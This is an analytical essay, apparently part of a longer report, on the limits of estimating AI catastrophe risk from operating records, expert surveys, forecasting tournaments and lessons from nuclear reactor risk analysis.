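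Suppose a company's agent completes 12 million runs in a year without a disaster. If the company used one version throughout, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25 per million. If it replaced the model every month and nothing carried over from one version to the next, the current version has only a million clean runs, and its upper bound is 3 per million. The right bound is probably between the two, because successive versions have a lot in common. But as Littlewood and Strigini observed, engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so they can't calculate how much of the old record applies to the current version.

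A method that has always worked may still fail the next time a developer uses it. If an assessor starts with no view about the method and sees n successes in a row, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a laboratory that has released ten models without a disaster, that is 11/12, so the next model has about an 8% chance of failing. This estimate is rough because it is based on every model being equally risky, while new models are usually more capable than old ones and people trust them with more.

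Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. A new version may also be much safer than the old one. Either way, the old record is less informative about the new system than about the old one.

A program can also become dangerous without changing. CrowdStrike's program for detecting intruders supplied 20 values for 21 fields, which did no harm while the files it read allowed any value in the last field. The program's clean record was accurate, but then a new kind of file crashed millions of computers. Engineers can often test a bridge or an engine under heavier loads than it will meet in use, and then rely on it under lighter ones. Software can rarely be tested this way, because it usually fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under heavier loads.

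Old records go out of date especially fast when agents form new connections. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. If a company expands from ten agents to 100, its old record covers less than 1% of the possible pairs, even if the original agents haven't changed.

Records also leave out kinds of harm that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each.

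American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. An exercise like that can show how much an insurer could lose from an unprecedented event, but someone still has to judge how likely the event is.

### Disasters that nobody survives to record

Some disasters would kill everyone who could have recorded them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate such risks when they rely on history. ("Anthropic" here refers to how an observer's existence affects the evidence.) Its main examples are asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes.

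A thousand planets like Earth can illustrate the calculation by Ćirković and colleagues. On each planet, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting during a given million years, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Supervolcanoes erupt on 500 planets, and life survives on 50 of those and on all of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, while the true probability of an eruption is 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the disasters become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that nobody could survive.

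In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half the evidence, because life's long survival is itself a reason to think deadly eruptions are rare.

The same numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that the geological record covers 11 million-year periods and contains one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among planets with survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues identified. But life is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the two effects favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, which agrees with a simple count of eruptions.

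Thomas supports this with a story about a Martian who studies Earth's geology. Unlike a human, the Martian could have found Earth lifeless, but both have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear war. It compares a dangerous world, in which humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War, with a safer one in which the chance was 90%. Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should, after surviving, give the dangerous one a probability of only 1.1%.

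Thomas's reply is persuasive, because Ćirković and colleagues give no good reason to ignore the evidence from survival. Thomas acknowledges, though, that the reply depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence. Even if the reply is right, the record is still short. After some 80 years without a nuclear war, the yearly probability of one could still be nearly 4%.

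Ordinary survivorship bias, which nobody disputes, is a more practical concern for AI assessors. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who were still alive. An assessor who examines only AI products still in use makes the same mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 products had a serious failure and their owners withdrew 8 of those 10. The assessor would find 2 failures among the remaining 92 products, a rate of about 2% instead of 10%.

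### When the calculation is wrong

Assessors who can't learn a risk from the record may calculate it from theory. But a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

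Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

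A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They sort mistakes by whether they lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory:

| Where the mistake lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones |
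| Model | A 1954 American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 |
| Theory | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before physicists knew that radioactive decay heats it |

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, but they also examine an older particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis put the probability of this below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

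Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that its safety argument relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic effect. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues present the omission as a flaw that the experts had missed. Thomas has since argued that Tegmark and Bostrom's method was mistaken. In either case, someone published a faulty argument about a risk to the whole planet, and nobody noticed the fault for years.

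According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With a figure that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. The probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is harder to deal with, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the collider. If it were also one in a billion, a mistake in the report would make no difference to the estimate. The formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate needs support from outside the calculation, not that every such estimate is a thousand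 times too low.

A second, independent argument can provide that support. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. Physicists built their case for the CERN collider this way, arguing that any black holes should evaporate, and that if they didn't, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The risk falls this far only if the arguments are independent, which is hard to ensure when the same experts write or check both.

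This correction makes little difference to most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, and a small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10%. The correction matters mainly for claims that a system is safe. If a developer calculates a one in a billion chance that its agents will escape control, an outside assessor should spend more time looking for flaws in the argument than checking the precision of the figure.

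### Counting near misses

The best reply to these difficulties is that assessors can count near misses and smaller accidents, which happen much more often than disasters, and track how they change. The RAND report gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, or about 174 for every death. The method that required 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate needs only about 50 million to measure the crash rate with the same precision. Nuclear engineers study precursors to reactor accidents for this reason, and some tests of AI models estimate rare behaviour from more common behaviour.

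To estimate the risk of a disaster, an assessor multiplies the number of near misses by the chance that each one becomes a disaster. If a company has 50 near misses a year and one in 1,000 would become a disaster, the risk is 5% a year. Chance alone might move the count of 50 up or down by about 14. The 1 in 1,000 figure is much less certain, and for a disaster that has never happened, it has to come from a model or a guess. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the company should expect a disaster every two years on average.

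The ratio can also change with the technology. Driverless cars might have few minor crashes but occasionally make a fatal mistake that no human would make, so a low crash rate would make them seem safer than they are. A near miss is also ambiguous, since it may show that the safeguards work or that they almost failed. Trends are easier to interpret. If near misses rise from 50 to 100 in a year while usage and reporting stay the same, something has probably got worse, even if nobody knows how many near misses lead to disaster.

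Near misses can also help check risk estimates calculated from a model. Ord and colleagues recommend testing whether a model that predicts rare catastrophes also predicts the right number of smaller accidents. A model that fails this test is probably wrong about the catastrophes too, although passing doesn't prove it is right about them.

The main public sources on past AI failures are incident databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm and near harm involving AI, and anyone can submit one. Its entries include crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, fraud with cloned voices and harmful advice from chatbots. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find such events in news reports. Assessors can use these databases to see which kinds of failure have happened and how they came about, and developers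 can use them as a reminder of others' mistakes.

The two databases are much less useful for estimating rates. Both rely heavily on the news, so they over-represent events that are visible, dramatic or involve famous companies, and they miss many in places with little press coverage. A near miss that engineers catch inside a company rarely becomes public, though METR has compiled a separate catalogue of incidents involving AI agents. The databases also don't record how often people use each system without trouble. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more failures, more use or more interest from journalists.

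Minor incidents are especially likely to go unreported, even where reporting is well established. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes on American roads are not reported. Suppose that AI systems cause 10 severe incidents and 10,000 minor ones in a year, and that a database records 9 of the severe incidents but only 100 of the minor ones. About 8% of its entries would be severe, when the true share is 0.1%. An assessor who used that 8% to forecast severe incidents from a company's complete log of minor ones would overestimate the danger by a factor of about eighty.

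Cascades are even harder to record. The bank may report a failed payment and the cloud provider a slow server, while nobody reports that one led to the other. The database would then contain at most two small incidents, and an assessor could not tell that they belonged to the same chain.

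## Can expert surveys put a reliable number on AI catastrophe?

When the record is too short to show how likely a catastrophe is, assessors can ask experts. Surveys can collect experts' reasons and show where they disagree, but nobody has shown that the experts' probabilities of catastrophe are accurate. In a major survey published in 2026, experts considered each risk separately, so the figures can't be combined into one overall risk, and they leave out the links between risks through which failures cascade.

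### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. After reading the others' comments, one expert changed their rating of the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting agents.

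The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios: "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

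Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
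| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. Multi-agent risks, the category that includes cascading failures, were not among the five most severe. With mitigations, their probability of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%.

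### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody can check this for catastrophes that have never happened. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

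Press coverage was less careful. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, so an expert could have expected one in which nobody died. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their measure a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Axios also reported that all five risks in the table stayed above 10% with mitigations, but two fell below 10%.

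Some of the catastrophes may not have been single events. According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", without specifying whether it had to happen all at once. Losses of $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion over that period without any disaster. One expert thought mitigations would struggle to keep the yearly losses from biased AI below that amount. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

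An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 92%, the average is 11%, although nobody gave an answer close to it. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The 95% intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

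The surveyed experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer, and experts may worry most about the risks they study. They also read each other's answers between rounds, which helps clear up misunderstandings but makes their views less independent. The study had 109 experts on multi-agent risks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to only about five independent experts by Kohli's formula for effective votes.

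Even the ranking of the risks depends on the question asked. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24, but it ranked twentieth by severity.

### Why the figures can't be combined

Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

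Using the estimates from Saeri and colleagues for 18 AI risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 90% if the risks were independent. It would be 21.5%, the largest single estimate, if they overlapped completely, so that one event would count as a catastrophe under all 18. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the overlap, and they warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely.

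The survey answers imply either that the overall chance of catastrophe is much higher than 21.5% or that the risks overlap a great deal. The average number of risks that lead to catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they overlap. The five risks in the table add up to 0.9 and the other 13 to at least 1.3, for a total of at least 2.2. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, the average catastrophe would have to fall under at least about ten of the 18 risks.

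Some risk categories overlap by definition. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Other risks share a cause. Slattery told Burnham that competition "creates other risks", since companies racing each other may neglect safety, which could make many kinds of failure more likely at once. One expert in the study similarly described multi-agent systems as mainly a catalyst for other risks.

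Cascades are a third kind of overlap, in which one failure causes another. Suppose that a banking collapse and a national blackout each have a 10% chance of happening by 2030. If they are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one and a 1% chance of both. If half of all banking collapses instead led to a blackout, and each event still had a 10% chance overall, the chance of at least one would fall to 15%, but the chance of both would rise to 5%. Experts asked about each event separately would correctly answer 10% whether or not the events were linked.

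The scale's top level is also too broad to show how bad a cascade could become. It includes everything from $100 billion in losses to global economic collapse, and from a million deaths to human extinction. An expert who expected one disaster to set off nine others could give the same answer as someone who expected only the first.

Researchers could ask experts how likely one catastrophe would be if another had already happened. But 24 risks would require 552 such questions, counting each pair in both directions, and chains of three would add thousands more. Saeri and colleagues already had to keep their categories broad to avoid overburdening the experts.

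### The forecasters' record

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence of how far to trust such judgements. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions.

The institute later scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

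Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The two groups were about equally accurate on near-term questions, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of long-term catastrophic risk.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate how soon dangerous systems will arrive. But a catastrophe depends on much more than capability. For AI to help someone start a pandemic, a model must be capable enough, a person must misuse it, safeguards must fail and the outbreak must spread. If a forecaster put the chance that a model is capable enough at 30% when it should have been 90%, correcting the mistake would triple the estimated risk of a pandemic. A mistake about safeguards or public health could change the estimate far more, and being good at predicting AI progress is little evidence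 that a forecaster can predict either.

Testing forecasts of rare events also takes many more questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 2% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, the second forecaster looks slightly better, but there was a 46% chance of no disasters even if the first was right. By the 3/n rule, ruling out the 2% estimate would take about 150 such questions without a disaster.

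The tournament's organisers couldn't wait for the answers to the most distant questions, so they sometimes rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). This encourages people to think about others' arguments, but if everyone shares the same mistake, they can all earn the reward.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

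In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that expert surveys cannot give a reliable probability of AI catastrophe. A probability can come from the frequency of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. They think neither is available for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting something so rare. They would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

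One reply is that governments can't avoid the question, because doing nothing also assumes something about the risk. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss is worth buying if that chance is above 2%. A government that refuses to buy it because the estimates are unreliable is acting as though the chance were lower.

The estimate also only needs to be accurate enough for the decision. In this example, it doesn't matter whether the true chance is 5% or 20%, because the safeguard is worth buying either way. But some disagreements are much wider. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and concerned participants put it at 25%. If a decision depends on which group is right, averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

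Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". They cite guidelines for dams, but engineers can calculate a dam's risk partly from flood records and tests of materials. The study's figures are averages of opinion. Even if they are far too high, they could still be alarming. If 10% were a hundred times too high, the true risk would be about 0.02% a year, which is still 200 times the one-in-a-million yearly risk that American nuclear regulators set as a goal for a large radioactive release from one reactor.

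Researchers may also use expert forecasts because they have nothing better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament as "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes. The tournament may well be the best source available, but its forecasts could still be inaccurate, and any errors in them carry over into whatever is calculated from them. The same is true when risk modellers use expert judgements to fill in their diagrams.

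Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest when a policy is expensive and worthwhile only if the higher estimates are right. It is weaker for cheap precautions, which even a sceptic might accept. For disputed cases, governments could ask experts to test each other's arguments instead of averaging their estimates. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team produce an estimate while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

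### Belief and plausibility instead of one number

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes separating what experts know from what they don't. For example, a six-sided die might have three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

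Lohn calls the first figure belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The second is plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He asks experts to divide 100% among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could therefore mean very different things. With no ignorance, belief and plausibility would both be 21.5%, but with 90% ignorance, belief would be about 2% and plausibility about 92%. A government might buy safeguards in the first case and pay for research in the second, but it can't determine from the study's figures which case applies.

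In one of Lohn's examples, expert A gives catastrophe a 15% chance and expert B gives it 20%. An analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so multiplies their figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance. A then has 4.5% for catastrophe and 25.5% against it, while B has 6% and 24%. If the experts rely on independent evidence, the analyst multiplies each of A's figures by each of B's:

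| | A: catastrophe (0.045) | A: no catastrophe (0.255) | A: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: catastrophe (0.06) | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0420, catastrophe |
| B: no catastrophe (0.24) | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1680, no catastrophe |
| B: ignorance (0.7) | 0.0315, catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe | 0.4900, ignorance |

The three catastrophe cells add up to a belief of 7.6%. The two conflict cells add up to 2.6%, which Yager's rule treats as further ignorance. Adding both figures to the 49% already assigned to ignorance gives a plausibility of about 59%. The analyst can report that the evidence for catastrophe is weak but the evidence against it is far from conclusive.

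The result depends on whether the two experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%. The difference grows with more experts. If ten experts each assigned 70% to ignorance and an analyst treated them as independent, the share that all ten assigned to ignorance would be only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if all ten had read the same reports, they would know little more together than one of them did alone.

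Lohn acknowledges that some ways of combining evidence give strange results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a 100% chance of a tumour, because the rule discards conflicting answers and a tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

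The inputs are still guesses, as Lohn admits, and someone has to choose figures such as the 30% reliability. High plausibility is also easy to misread. Lohn suggests alarmingly high figures could motivate stronger policies, but a person who knows nothing about a technology would have to give any disaster from it a plausibility of 100%. There is little evidence either way about cascades among AI agents, so the method would probably give them low belief and high plausibility. Those figures would describe the evidence better than a single probability, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on a danger it can't rule out.

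## Did risk analysis foresee the worst accidents in older industries?

Risk analysts in the nuclear and space industries foresaw several of the weaknesses that later led to disaster, but their estimates of the overall risk were much less reliable. An American study warned about small leaks and operator error before the accident at Three Mile Island, and a later analysis warned about the kind of falling debris that led to the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. Analysts did worst with events that disable several safeguards at once, such as the flood at Fukushima.

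Nuclear regulators also began by polling experts, who in 1957 put the chance of the worst kind of reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of such a low probability.

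In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead a team that would calculate the risk. The work took about 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the regulation of reactors, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

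### How fault trees and event trees work

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. No American commercial reactor of the type Rasmussen studied had had such a core melt, so his team couldn't estimate the frequency from past cases. But the team did have data on how often pumps, valves and operators failed, much of it from other industries.

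Analysts build a fault tree backward from an unwanted event. If either of two failures would cause the event, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If the event requires both failures, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

One tree in the study deals with the loss of electricity to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current (AC) to run and direct current (DC) to control the AC supply, so losing either one disables them. AC power fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. The study uses 1 in 1,000 as an example for both AC and DC failure. The figures for the grid and the generators below are invented to match:

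| Failure | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside grid | Given | 0.02 |
| Diesel generators | Given | 0.05 |
| AC power (grid and generators both fail) | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| DC power | Given | 0.001 |
| Electricity to safety systems (AC or DC fails) | 0.001 + 0.001 | 0.002 |

The tree can also guide spending. A second, independent set of generators would make AC failure 20 times rarer, but the total would fall only from 0.002 to 0.00105, because DC power would be as unreliable as before.

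An event tree runs forward from the first fault and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. In one sequence from the study, a reactor loses the outside grid about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that supplies cooling water then fails 1.5 times in 10,000. Operators can still prevent a melt if they get the grid back within about an hour, but they fail to do so 20% of the time. The yearly probability of a core melt by this route is

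0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006,

or about 1 in 170,000.

The middle figure already allows for one failure making another more likely. While the grid is working, the backup system fails only 0.4 times in 10,000. An analyst who used that rate would have estimated this kind of accident to be almost four times rarer than the study did.

### One in 20,000

Rasmussen's team added up the sequences and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. American reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record could rule out only rates above one melt per 67 reactor-years, so nearly all the confidence in the estimate came from the calculation.

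The study's executive summary gave little sense of this. For example, it presented 100 reactors as no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite. After heavy criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", because the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong and the study team had not managed to quantify common-cause failures.

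Some of the mistakes they found would have made reactors look too dangerous. For instance, the team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no tree can include every path to an accident. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could show. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis told a television interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but impossible to check.

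Researchers for the electricity industry disagreed about the direction of the error, arguing that the Reactor Safety Study had probably overestimated the risk (*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*). If it had underestimated the risk, they argued, it did so by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), wrote to Congress that the commission did not consider the overall risk figure reliable but still supported wider use of the method. The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later.

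### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held almost all the radioactive material.

Rasmussen's team had anticipated an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. It found that in pressurised-water reactors, the type used there, small leaks would cause more core melts than anything else. It estimated that holes between half an inch and two inches wide would lead to a melt about once in 50,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times as often as large pipe breaks. The team also counted operator error as a major cause. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was paying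 too little attention to both findings. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an essay by the agency's historian, credits the accident with rescuing the study's reputation.

The accident fit less well with the estimate of 1 in 20,000. American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years by then, and at that rate there was only about a 2% chance that any would have melted, although one early accident could still have been bad luck.

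Chernobyl, in 1986, is weak evidence of the study's accuracy, because Rasmussen's team had analysed only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. In the Soviet reactor, power could surge when cooling water boiled away, and there was no Western-style containment building. But anyone who had taken 1 in 20,000 as the risk of nuclear power in general would have been using a figure that excluded this design.

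At Fukushima, in 2011, three light-water reactors melted down. By then commercial reactors around the world had run for about 14,400 reactor-years. The observed rate of disaster depends on what one counts:

| Counted up to March 2011 | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, all reactors | 5 | 14,400 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents, all reactors | 3 | 14,400 | 1 in 4,800 |
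| Accidents, light-water reactors | 2 | About 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents, American reactors | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |

A small part of the fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these three cases would raise the worldwide rate to 1 in 1,800. The rate would fall if the years since Fukushima were included, because the world's reactors had passed 20,000 reactor-years by the end of 2024 without another melt.

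The fairest comparison is with light-water reactors, counting Fukushima as one accident because one wave caused all three meltdowns. These reactors had two accidents in 10,000 reactor-years, and that rate of 1 in 5,000 is four times the study's estimate. But two accidents are too few to measure a rate well, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 41,000. If the study's estimate was right, there was still a 9% chance of two or more accidents. The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world's light-water reactors, but 10,000 reactor-years are not enough to show that it was wrong.

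### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose that a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. That cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the safeguards fail together about once in 1,000. The plant is a thousand times less safe than the first calculation suggested, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before.

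Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. The chance of all four failing together would be 1 in 100 million if they were independent, but with the shared cause it stays at about 1 in 1,000. Even if only 1% of failures had a shared cause, the original three would fail together about once in 10,000. An assessor therefore learns more by looking for shared causes than by measuring each safeguard more precisely.

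Rasmussen's team knew this, and called common-cause failure the most uncertain part of its work. When it considered whether an earthquake would destroy two safety systems, it estimated that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of both failing would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if the systems always failed together. The team lacked the information to choose, so it took a value in between, 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 in either direction.

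A fire had already shown how one cause could disable many safeguards. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to insulation around the electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, but operators improvised another way to cool it. Rasmussen's team later estimated that such fires would add about 20% to the risk of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added so little to the risk.

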